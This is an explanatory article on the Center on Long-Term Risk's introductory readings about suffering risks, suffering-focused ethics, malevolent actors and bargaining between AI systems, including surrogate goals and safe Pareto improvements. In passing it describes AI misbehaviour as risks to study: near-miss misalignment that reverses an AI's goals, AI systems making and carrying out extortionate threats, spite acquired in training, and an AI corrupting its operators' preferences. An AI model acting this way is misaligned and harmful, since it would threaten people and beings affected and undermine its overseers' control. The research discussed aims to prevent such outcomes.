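# The Center on Long-Term Risk's introductory readings on s-risks and cooperative AI

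## What the reading list is and how much of it is public

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a charity in London that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and what might prevent it. It also makes grants and tries to build a community of researchers to work on the problem. CLR's current concerns, according to its *About us* page, are harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them.

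"The CLR reading list" could mean either the few introductory essays on CLR's website, which anyone can read, or the weekly readings for the introductory online courses it has run since 2022. Unlike the essays, most of the course readings are hard to identify, because CLR has published the courses' subjects but hardly any of the readings' titles.

CLR dates its founding to July 2013 on its *Transparency* page. Volunteers did all the work that year, and spending in 2014 was 28,422 US dollars. For most of its history CLR was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, where money and effort do the most good.) CLR became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021, and the Swiss foundation ceased operations in 2025.

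The Center on Long-Term Risk was called the Foundational Research Institute until 6 March 2020. The organisation admitted that the old name was confusing and rather grandiose for a small research group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). UK law also protects the word "institute". The staff put "suffering" in the tagline rather than the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. Two of the introductory essays date from 2016, so older references to them may use the earlier name.

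### Suffering risks, transformative AI and cooperative AI

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of events that would bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", in the words of CLR's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions can affect.

The essay seems to have originally defined s-risks by comparison with past suffering. CLR's *Research* catalogue includes a 2017 FAQ in which Tobias Baumann quotes the essay's definition as suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". CLR last edited the essay in August 2019, and its definition now uses a comparison with the future instead. If the future turns out to be enormous, an event could meet the old definition by causing far more suffering than all of Earth's history, but might not meet the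 new one because that suffering would be a tiny part of what is to come.

One of the essay's examples involves a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Suppose such an AI controls the resources of many planets and is indifferent to suffering. It might build supercomputers and simulate past Earths on them for scientific purposes. If the simulated creatures can feel, they will suffer from hunger and injuries in every simulation the AI's research requires. The example assumes that digital minds can suffer, and the CLR researcher Anthony DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) that philosophers dispute this.

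DiGiovanni uses factory farming as a historical parallel. By 2020 the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year. Even this would not have counted as an s-risk under the older definition, which required an s-risk to exceed the suffering on Earth, including that of farmed animals.

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. An s-risk concerns how much suffering the future contains, whether or not humans survive. Both can happen together, since the AI in the example might have killed everyone before it built its supercomputers. But a plague could wipe out humanity without creating suffering on a cosmic scale, and the essay describes an s-risk that involves no extinction. In that case, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Happy beings still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, and civilisation has achieved nearly all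 of its potential, but the event is an s-risk because so many lives are miserable.

This is also why the essay objects to the broader term "existential risk". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 to cover both the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. The term can therefore include both a lifeless universe and one full of misery, which are very different outcomes for someone who cares mainly about suffering.

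Transformative AI (TAI) is AI powerful enough to change civilisation radically, whatever kind of system it is. CLR uses the term throughout its course descriptions to distinguish the systems it worries about from AI in general.

Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at cooperating with one another and at helping people cooperate. The 2016 essay describes one way this relates to suffering. In a conflict between a compassionate party and a callous one, the callous party could threaten to create suffering to extort concessions. If powerful AI systems bargain for rival groups, s-risks depend partly on whether those systems can reach agreement without making such threats, or at least without carrying them out. According to the 2021 review collected with CLR's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), CLR helped the field grow by advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research on grants, and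 two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a CLR paper on cooperative AI.

### The three essays in the website menu

In April 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk website had a menu headed "Fundamentals", with three entries. The first linked to an essay defending suffering-focused ethics. The other two were labelled "Risks of astronomical suffering: a neglected priority" and "Intro to s-risk reduction".

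A copy of the Center on Long-Term Risk site saved two years later, in April 2026, has the same heading and entries. This list is the closest thing CLR has had to an official public reading list.

The first two entries correspond to essays from 2016. CLR's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, published in August, defends moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. The essay on s-risks followed in September. It has no byline on CLR's site, but DiGiovanni credits it to David Althaus and Lukas Gloor.

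No CLR essay with exactly the third title was found, but the entry was most likely DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide*. At the foot of the September essay, CLR lists three texts in a numbered series, with the guide third, after the two essays from 2016. An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, also suggests this. Under the late 2023 announcement of CLR's second introductory course, a reader asked why CLR considered AI conflict and malevolent actors the most important sources of s-risk. Someone, apparently a member of staff, referred the reader to Section 3.2 of "our new intro to s-risks article".

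By 30 June 2026 the menu had gone, and the word "Fundamentals" appeared on the Center on Long-Term Risk site only in the name of a course, the Fundamentals Program, under the heading "Get involved". In April the research menu had also included pages on priority areas and on a "measurement agenda"; by the end of June it had links to CLR's two current research agendas instead. CLR therefore probably dropped the essays from the menu as part of a general reorganisation, and their removal is weak evidence that it has changed its mind about them. All three are still in the *Research* catalogue, among some 140 outputs that go back to 2009, but the menu no longer presents them as the place to begin.

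The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not seem to have replaced them with another list. Its site has an llms.txt file, a plain-text index written for language models, that lists what CLR considers its main pages. These are the two research agendas and eight general pages, including those on staff, grants and donations. None of them is an introductory reading list. CLR does keep a public bibliography on one technical topic, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, however they would have bargained without it. The bibliography is useful to someone who already knows they want this topic.

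One commenter on the forum post that links to the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* wanted a longer section on next steps and suggested pointing to reading lists on relevant topics.

### The readings in the courses

The Center on Long-Term Risk must use a much longer reading list for its courses, since participants read something new each week, but it has said little about that list in public. When it announced its first introductory fellowship, for February and March 2022, it wrote that participants would "likely read relevant material" each week and that it would finalize the program according to their needs. One reader asked in the comments whether a syllabus was available. The stored copy of the post shows no reply.

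In the second round, each small group of participants chose its last topic from a list, so there may never have been one set of readings that everybody shared, even within a round.

Later course pages have more detail about subjects and none about texts. The fellowship became the Foundations Course in 2024, and on the *CLR Foundations Course* page CLR gives its priority areas:

- safety in settings with several AI systems
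- AI governance
- epistemology
- risks from malevolent or fanatical actors
- macrostrategy, which is research on the large-scale interventions that would make the long-term future better

The *Winter 2024 CLR Foundations Course* page has a week-by-week timetable, but it gives only dates. The *CLR Fundamentals Program* page, for the round running in December 2026, mentions weekly readings but names no titles. It adds two newer subjects, SPIs and model personas (the bundles of correlated character traits that language models display). A search of CLR's site and the forum turned up no complete syllabus for any round, though CLR presumably gives one to participants.

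The subjects alone are not enough to reconstruct the reading list. Malevolent actors, for instance, have been on the program since 2022, and CLR's catalogue has an obvious text for that week, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a 2020 essay by Althaus and Baumann. At least one group has very likely read it, but CLR does not name it on any of these course pages, and the catalogue holds several plausible texts for most of the other subjects. A syllabus made by matching subjects to titles would be a guess about what a sensible course leader might choose.

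One course page does name specific readings. In August 2026 CLR scheduled a separate, more technical course for people who want to work on bargaining between AI systems. CLR warns applicants on the *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program* page that the most formally dense readings will be "DiGiovanni et al. (2024)" and sections 1 to 4 of "Oesterheld & Conitzer (2021)".

The 2021 paper is *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The other is almost certainly *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé. CLR's catalogue lists that paper as a 2025 conference paper, but no other paper there fits the topic and author order as well.

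This is only part of the list. CLR mentions the two papers to show how hard the reading gets, and does not name the easier texts. It expects participants to finish the course able to describe the main open problems in each part of its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026). To do that, they would probably need to read the agenda, or at least a summary of it.

### The main works and the evidence for each

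Two more works are important for understanding what CLR teaches about conflict, although no evidence has turned up that it assigns either. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda by Clifton, whom CLR hired as research director shortly before it changed its name. CLR writes in its catalogue that the agenda still influences its priorities, especially its work on SPIs. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* opens a 2022 series by Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work people can do.

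The kinds of evidence in the table support different conclusions. If an essay is in the website menu, CLR recommended it to any visitor who wanted the basics. Course participants may not have read it for the course, though, since they may have known it already. A mention on the SPI course page is good evidence for that course but weak evidence for the general one, where the readings may well be less technical.

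| Work | Author | Year | Subject | Evidence of use as introductory reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* | CLR, no byline | 2016 | Reasons to give priority to preventing suffering | Website menu |
| *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* | Althaus and Gloor | 2016 | What s-risks are and why they get little attention | Website menu |
| *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* | DiGiovanni | 2023 | Causes of s-risks and possible interventions | Website menu (probable match) |
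| *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* | Clifton | 2020 | A research program on preventing conflict between AI systems | None found |
| *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* | Oesterheld and Conitzer | 2021 | The formal idea of an SPI | SPI course page, sections 1 to 4 |
| *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* | Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni | 2022 | Conditions under which work on AI conflict helps | None found |
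| *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* | DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé | 2024 | When agents would choose to use SPIs | SPI course page (probable match) |
| *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* | DiGiovanni | 2026 | Open problems in research on SPIs | SPI course page, as a subject of study |

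## The texts that introduce suffering risks

### Four reasons to give priority to suffering

*The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* came first in the old website menu. It is a work of moral philosophy and hardly mentions technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk published it without a byline, but DiGiovanni credits it to Lukas Gloor. Gloor describes four intuitions rather than a finished moral theory. He illustrates each with a thought experiment and thinks any one of them could make suffering a moral priority.

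The first is that helping those who exist matters more than creating happy beings. In one thought experiment, one planet is empty and 1,000 beings live in misery on another. A traveller can either create a million happy beings on the empty planet or give the thousand what they need to live well. Many people would help the thousand. Yet most would also rather see 1,000 happy beings become miserable than keep them happy by creating a million new miserable ones. People therefore seem to count the suffering of merely possible beings in full, but not their happiness. Gloor admits that some versions of this view have odd results. For example, if creating a happy life is always neutral, then creating a very happy child is no better than creating a fairly happy one.

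The second intuition is that nothing can make up for suffering as bad as torture. Gloor offers a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Some people would choose the torture, and Gloor responds to them with a comparison. Someone who walks over hot sand to reach the sea accepts pain for their own later pleasure. He then imagines a computer that could create separate moments of experience, using 10% of its power for hot-sand pain and 90% for the pleasure of swimming. No memory or anticipation connects these moments, so whoever feels the pain gets nothing in return, and it is much less obvious that anyone should run the program. A person can therefore accept a trade within their own life without accepting the same trade between different individuals.

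Gloor's third intuition, that happiness is simply the absence of suffering, has roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism. In a thought experiment supporting it, a thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but someone could release a harmless gas that would make them euphoric. This might be nice, but it doesn't seem important, whereas turning the mild pain of a thousand people into agony would be terrible. The example is not decisive, because if the monks were already euphoric, taking the euphoria away might seem bad, and Gloor concedes that this framing could change some people's minds.

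The last intuition is that other values have diminishing returns. A civilisation of ten billion perfectly happy people could multiply its population by a billion, but everyone's life would get worse and include some strong suffering. Most people would probably keep the smaller civilisation. Many of them would still gladly double it if every life stayed perfect, so they value additional happy lives, but less and less as the number grows. Few people think a miserable life matters less because many others are miserable too.

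This intuition is especially relevant to s-risks because they involve such large populations. Suppose happiness can never add more than a fixed total value V, and each miserable life subtracts a constant amount d. If a share s of N lives is miserable, the future is bad overall once N is greater than V/(s × d), so a big enough future would be bad even if only a tiny share of its inhabitants were miserable. Gloor gives no such formula, and warns that the intuition is hard to formalise without absurd results, such as the conclusion that it is bad to create an almost perfectly happy person with a few minor pains.

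Critics often target negative utilitarianism, whose strictest form holds that only reducing suffering matters. In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that the strict view would favour painlessly destroying the world, however happy its inhabitants were. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who defends suffering-focused views, wrote a critical reply. He has also argued that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would approve of killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. This is a fair answer to a traditional utilitarian, but someone who rejects both theories can still find Ord's objection convincing.

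Gloor's case does not depend on the strict view, though. He writes that most suffering-focused views allow other things to matter, and Knutsson and Vinding also describe some that give positive well-being a moral role. With these milder views, the difficulty is instead to explain what it means for suffering to count "more" than happiness when the two have no common unit. DiGiovanni solves this by comparing people. If A would accept one more case of kidney stones in the world in exchange for a thousand more experiences of falling in love, and B would not, then B's ethics is more suffering-focused than A's.

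### Scale, probability and neglect

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Althaus and Gloor turn from values to predictions. They argue that almost any powerful agent, whatever its goals, would want to settle space because most resources are there. If the agent used even a small part of those resources in ways that involved suffering, as in the example of the simulated Earths, the total suffering would be enormous.

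On probability, they argue that there are many routes to such an outcome and only one has to happen. To take invented numbers, ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. People tend to underestimate probabilities of this kind. But the scenarios in the essay are not independent, because several require digital minds that can suffer and most require large-scale space settlement. If either turns out to be impossible, many scenarios are ruled out together, and the combined probability could be much closer to that of a single scenario.

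Althaus and Gloor also think people neglect s-risks for psychological reasons. Thinking about vast suffering is depressing, and the victims may be strange minds in the distant future. Extinction is easier to care about because it threatens oneself and one's family. They wrote that CLR was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks, which is no longer true. DiGiovanni adds that the problem may be less neglected than it looks, since work that many people already do for other reasons, such as reducing political polarisation, could also reduce s-risks.

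The essay's comparison with extinction depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering that a person expects in the future and on the person's exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. Preventing extinction is good by that person's values only if the expected ratio is higher than the exchange rate. Someone who expects a ratio of 1,000 to 1 should want humanity to survive if their exchange rate is 100, but not if it is 10,000. Notable effective altruists privately put the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1, according to Althaus and Gloor, who think this is far too high but agree that the ratio is probably above one. They still urge people who worry about s-risks to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction.

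### The three premises in the *Beginner's guide*

The Center on Long-Term Risk published the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* on 5 September 2023. In a forum post, it called the guide an "updated introduction to s-risks", which makes it even more likely that the guide is the third menu entry.

DiGiovanni sets out three premises behind the priority of s-risks:

1. People should focus on the long-term future, and can predictably improve it.
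2. Reducing intense suffering should be among the top priorities in that work.
3. The best way to reduce it is to prevent the worst plausible outcomes.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody can foresee the effects of their actions over thousands of years. DiGiovanni replies that the world may soon enter a state that lasts for a very long time. For instance, an AI with fixed goals would have reason to make sure its successors shared them, so the first AI to defeat its rivals might determine the long-term future. People today would then only have to predict what makes one lasting state more likely than another. He admits it may be very hard to tell which of these states is more prone to s-risks.

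On the second premise, DiGiovanni thinks that people without suffering-focused values could also prioritise s-risks. Someone unsure which moral view is right might favour reducing s-risks because most views hold that severe suffering is bad but differ on what is good. Extra work on s-risks might also achieve more than work elsewhere because the field is small. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty instead favours preventing extinction, so that humanity survives to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that human values may also stop shaping the future in scenarios with s-risks, and then nobody could act on what they had worked out.

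People can agree that s-risks are bad and still disagree about whether to prioritise them. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate organisation that works on s-risks, points out that virtually all views can support reducing them "if all else is equal", but all else is often not equal. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers extinction, astronomical suffering and the loss of positive value together, partly because reducing one risk may increase another. DiGiovanni accepts that a classical utilitarian who expects a mostly happy future can put preventing extinction first if s-risks are improbable enough. Prioritising s-risks therefore does not strictly require suffering-focused ethics, but without it the case depends heavily on how probable s-risks are and how easily people can reduce them. DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote that nobody has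 presented a case for s-risks being highly probable.

The third premise also depends on probability. DiGiovanni assumes that a few factors, which people can influence, account for much of the expected suffering, and that the worst futures are many times worse than a typical one. Suppose a typical future contains 10 units of suffering and the worst contains 10,000. Lowering the chance of the worst future by one percentage point, so that a typical one takes its place, prevents about 100 units on average, ten times as much as removing all suffering from the typical future. But if the worst future had only a 0.1% chance to begin with, eliminating that chance would prevent about 10 units, roughly the same as removing all suffering from the typical future. These numbers are invented, and DiGiovanni gives no estimates of his own. He argues that typical futures may improve without much help, because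 health has improved over time and technology may end familiar causes of suffering.

### Three classes of s-risk

DiGiovanni takes his classification from a 2018 typology by Tobias Baumann:

| Class | What causes the suffering | Examples in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Agents pursue some other goal and suffering is a side effect | Forced labour by digital minds, detailed simulations of evolution, spreading wildlife to other planets |
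| Agential | Someone creates suffering on purpose | A sadistic dictator, extreme punishment, AI systems that harm one another's interests in a conflict |
| Natural | No agent intervenes | Animals on other planets that suffer from hunger and disease |

Conflict belongs in the agential class even if no AI system has suffering as a goal in itself, because the systems may still cause it deliberately as a tactic. Agents can also move a problem from one class to another. A civilisation that settled space could rescue animals on distant planets, but it would also gain the power to cause much more suffering than it relieved.

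DiGiovanni argues that making an AI follow human intentions would not remove all these risks. A well-aligned AI could belong to a sadist, or to people who want to fill the galaxy with wildlife and do not care about the animals' welfare.

The Center on Long-Term Risk put AI conflict and malevolent actors first among the causes in the late 2023 course announcement, but the guide does not rank them.

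### The dispute over near misses

The reader who questioned this ranking cited a web page that listed partly aligned systems and the unforeseen side goals of unaligned systems as the most likely sources of s-risks from advanced AI. On this view, malevolent actors are a lesser concern, and conflict might count as one of the side goals.

A "near miss" is an AI whose makers almost succeed in giving it good values. DiGiovanni explains why this could be worse than complete failure. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal is unlikely to try to increase it. An AI trained to reduce suffering has to represent suffering in its goals, and a small error might reverse them. In a similar case in 2019, OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it maximise such text instead. An AI might also aim to benefit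 all sentient minds but have a mistaken idea of happiness, and fill the universe with minds that suffer.

CLR replied that, on its "current best guess", near misses are significantly less likely than other s-risks of comparable scale. It pointed to the guide's section on agential s-risks, which describes how near misses, malevolence and conflict could each come about but does not compare their probabilities.

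CLR still has some reason to rank conflict above near misses. The argument for near misses shows that an almost-aligned AI is more likely to aim for suffering than an AI with a random goal, but not that this is likely overall. The developers would have to get close to alignment, make one of the few errors that turn concern for suffering into a desire for it, and miss the error until it was too late to correct. Conflict requires only that powerful agents with different goals fail to reach an agreement. But nobody has good estimates for any of these steps, and CLR's ranking is a judgement that a reasonable person could dispute.

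Whether near misses are the main danger affects what people should work on, because if they were, making AI slightly better aligned could make the worst outcomes more likely. DiGiovanni takes this possibility seriously enough to include research on reducing near misses among the most robust targeted approaches.

### Malevolent actors

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is about people who score very high on at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The traits tend to occur together, and people who have them often want power and may be unusually good at getting it.

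The worst case in the article is a dictator with advanced AI who rules permanently, with nobody left to restrain any sadism. A malevolent leader could also do harm less directly, for example by being reckless, which might mean ignoring warning signs while developing an AI and releasing a misaligned one. CLR's two main concerns overlap because malevolent people, who are probably more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, could also make AI conflict worse.

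The historical evidence comes largely from dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Historians may also look harder for malevolent traits in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers, such as great-power war and totalitarianism, "fairly weak".

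One of Althaus and Baumann's main proposals is to develop tests for malevolence that a clever person cannot cheat. Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, which are easy to lie in. Much of the research on psychopaths is done on prisoners, who may be the wrong people to study. A widely used psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups, one for traits such as cruelty and lack of guilt, the other for traits such as impulsiveness. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second, because their self-control keeps them out of prison and away from therapists. Asking former colleagues about a candidate might work better than asking the candidate.

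A more controversial idea is to select against psychopathic and sadistic traits if people ever use genetic technology to produce highly intelligent humans. The text urges extreme caution about unintended harm.

*Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates the problem "sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours thinks working on it could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities to do so than in its top priority areas.

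### Baumann's broader approach

In *S-risks: An introduction*, Baumann (2017) uses factory farming as his central example. Most people who eat meat do not want animals to suffer, but industrial farming became possible and cheap, and people did not care enough to stop it. Baumann fears that digital minds could be treated the same way, since they may be economically useful and so unlike humans that people fail to recognise their suffering.

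He recommends some of the same technical work as CLR, including research on how to prevent extortion and escalating conflict. But he gives a good deal of attention to changing values and institutions, which could help even if nobody foresees the particular disaster. *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019) is based on the same idea. Just as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease it would cause, people can address conditions that make many s-risks more likely. Baumann's factors include political polarisation, inadequate security and law enforcement, and a lack of effort to prevent s-risks.

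Baumann developed the approach in a short book, *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). He explains in *New book on s-risks* that he wrote it mainly for effective altruists who already care about the long-term future. According to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or more. He suggests political reforms such as replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, but pays more attention to moral advocacy, especially persuading people to care about all sentient beings.

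DiGiovanni also discusses these broad approaches, and does not say that targeted ones are better overall. But his emphasis is different. He identifies technical work on AI conflict as a focus of CLR, and takes his examples of advocacy and political reform largely from CRS, which Baumann co-founded.

DiGiovanni is also wary of advocacy. People who learn to value digital minds or wild animals might create many more of them, some with miserable lives. Campaigning for one set of values may provoke others to campaign against it. And if an AI's training reflected concern for more kinds of beings, a near miss could harm more of them. This last risk is smaller if CLR is right that near misses are comparatively unlikely. Baumann also accepts that advocacy could backfire, but Rozas finds the harmful scenarios much less plausible than the beneficial ones.

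Rozas's more serious objection is that Baumann's definition of s-risks depends on the total amount of suffering. If a universe were full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort, then with enough people the discomfort would add up to an astronomical total. The definition would count this excellent future as a serious s-risk. CLR's 2016 definition is open to the same objection, because it also refers to amounts of suffering without requiring that the suffering be intense. DiGiovanni largely avoids the problem by discussing s-risks in terms of intense suffering.

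Rozas also complains that simple expected-value reasoning can make a tiny chance of a huge disaster outweigh everything else. This objection has limited force against an estimate of one in a thousand, since people often take precautions against smaller risks. It would matter much more if the true probability were one in a billion. The review does not report how Baumann arrived at his figure.

There is no public record of CLR assigning either Baumann's introduction or his book in a course. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide* cites the introduction and the article on malevolent actors, but not the book, which had come out the year before.

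## The texts on conflict and cooperation between AI systems

### Clifton's research agenda

Conflict between AI systems could be an s-risk because a system might carry out a threat to cause suffering. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) asks how to prevent this and other catastrophic failures of cooperation, such as wars and arms races. People using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail to cooperate in the same ways as AI systems that are independent agents with their own goals.

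War between rational sides is puzzling because they could agree to the outcome they expect from it and avoid the losses of fighting. Clifton starts with three explanations from the political scientist James Fearon. The two sides may not trust each other to keep an agreement. They may have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

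Clifton finds indivisibility the least plausible explanation. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War gives them 40 and 20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 20 and 0.4 × 100 − 20). If they let a simulator they both trust pick the winner with the same odds, they expect 60 and 40, so each is 20 better off than with war. But the loser then has to hand over the territory, so both sides must be able to commit to accepting the result.

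AI systems may be much better than people at making commitments credible, because they could let others inspect their code or build successors that have to keep a promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate anyway. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program.

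The same ability is dangerous in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems could race to commit themselves to threats in this way. More transparency might help, because a rival could notice dangerous preparations in time. But it might also make things worse, because a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

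Credibility is one of the agenda's six parts. The others are:

- strategy and governance, including whether it is safer for one actor or several to control powerful AI
- peaceful bargaining strategies
- research on cooperation using current machine-learning systems
- the behaviour of people who bargain with AI systems or supervise them
- unresolved problems in the theory of rational choice

Clifton also asks whether the research itself could do harm, for example by making threats more effective.

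### Why capable AI systems might still fight

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out what would have to be true for research on conflict to be worth doing, given that very intelligent systems might avoid costly wars without any help. The second post in the series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three main reasons why rational agents might end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some available agreement. Clifton believes the list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases.

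| Cause | Example | Possible remedy | Why the remedy could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | A country attacks because it thinks its rival will probably give up quickly | Each AI lets the other inspect a copy of it | An AI's willingness to fight may be too complex to verify |
| Inability to commit | A country attacks now because its rival will soon be stronger | The AIs build a joint successor that carries out a treaty | An AI that takes time to build it may fall behind its rivals |
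| Miscoordination | Both sides lock in demands that are incompatible | Each side makes its commitments depend on the other's | Each side may have to commit before it knows what the other will do |

More capable AI systems should be better at overcoming problems of private information and commitment, but perhaps not soon enough to prevent conflict. If they can start destructive wars before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors, they may at first be little better than humans at avoiding war. Small improvements could even increase the damage, since an agent whose threats are more credible may more often commit to carrying them out. Even if an agent can prove what it has committed to, its demands may still turn out to be incompatible with another agent's.

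Some preferences also make agents more willing to fight. A spiteful agent counts harm to its rival as a gain, which offsets part of its own losses. Training could produce spite by accident if it rewards an AI for doing better than its opponents, because the AI can then increase its reward by hurting an opponent, even if it does some harm to itself.

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. Clifton and colleagues describe several ways intent-aligned systems could still get into a conflict their operators would reject on reflection. Developers might lock in a design that cannot disclose information or make credible promises. An AI might unintentionally corrupt its operators' preferences, or a catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct an AI that had misunderstood them.

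Research on conflict could also be useful if alignment fails. Developers who could not give an AI good values might still be able to make it less spiteful or less fond of risk early in training, and this could prevent outcomes worse than extinction. The series does not estimate how likely any of these possibilities are. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that people who doubt the value of the work probably disagree with them about how likely such conflicts are, not about whether they are possible.

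### Whether good decision theory is enough

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In a collective action problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, everyone agrees on the outcome they want and only needs a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, everyone prefers some agreement to none but wants a different one. Two AIs that can read each other's code can solve the prisoner's dilemma but may still disagree about how to divide a galaxy.

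A popular response is that a good decision theory already defeats threats. On this view, an agent should make a fair demand and reject unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose one player proposes how to split 10 units, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 5 units an even split would have given. This deters greedy offers without always leaving both players with nothing.

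DiGiovanni objects that this deters only those who adjust their demands to the responder's policy. An agent might already have committed to a high demand because it expected others to back down. It might even ignore their policies so that nobody could influence it. Such a commitment would turn out badly against someone who used the fair policy, but the agent had to make it before knowing whom it would meet.

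The fair policy would solve the problem if virtually all powerful agents adopted it. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still choose differently because they have different beliefs about their rivals. DiGiovanni thinks intelligent agents will very probably avoid catastrophic conflict. He argues only against being almost certain of this, and his argument is convincing.

### How safe Pareto improvements work

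An SPI reduces the damage from failed bargaining without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk defines an SPI as a transformation f of the programs that agents follow when they bargain. Let p stand for the programs they would otherwise have used and uᵢ for agent i's payoff. Then f is an SPI on a set P of possible programs if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P.

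The change is "safe" because the inequality holds for every p, so the agents need not know which p they would have used.

By the end of its SPI course, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects participants to be able to answer questions such as these:

- What would be enough for rational agents to avoid conflict, and why might those conditions not hold?
- What are bargaining problems, and why don't intelligence and good decision theory solve them immediately?
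- How do surrogate goals, delegated game-playing and renegotiation work?
- Why might an agent not want to adopt an SPI beforehand, and what have researchers proved about overcoming these obstacles?
- What are the most important open problems in each part of the agenda?

In the final week, participants choose between an empirical stream on testing language models and a conceptual stream on topics such as the assumptions behind the 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé.

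Surrogate goals are the oldest of the three mechanisms. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice gives herself a new goal of preventing the creation of a particular platinum sphere. If Bob wants to extort resources from her, he can threaten to make the sphere, and carrying out that threat would harm nothing she originally cared about.

Clifton gives a version with numbers. Each cell shows the target's payoff according to its original values, followed by the threatener's payoff.

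| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat against the original goal | −5, 5 | −10, −2 |
| Threat against the surrogate goal | −5, 5 | 0, −1.9 |
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate goal because it loses slightly less by carrying out that threat. If the target refuses one threat in five, the surrogate goal raises the target's expected payoff per threat from −6 to −4, and the threatener's from 3.6 to 3.62. The target still loses resources whenever it gives in, as Baumann acknowledges. It must also give in to the new threats about as often as it would have given in to the old ones, or the threatener may go back to threatening what the target really values.

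The threatener has to believe that the new goal is real, which may be hard to prove. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds the problem of private information. If only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, the target cannot be sure that the threatener will prefer to threaten the surrogate goal.

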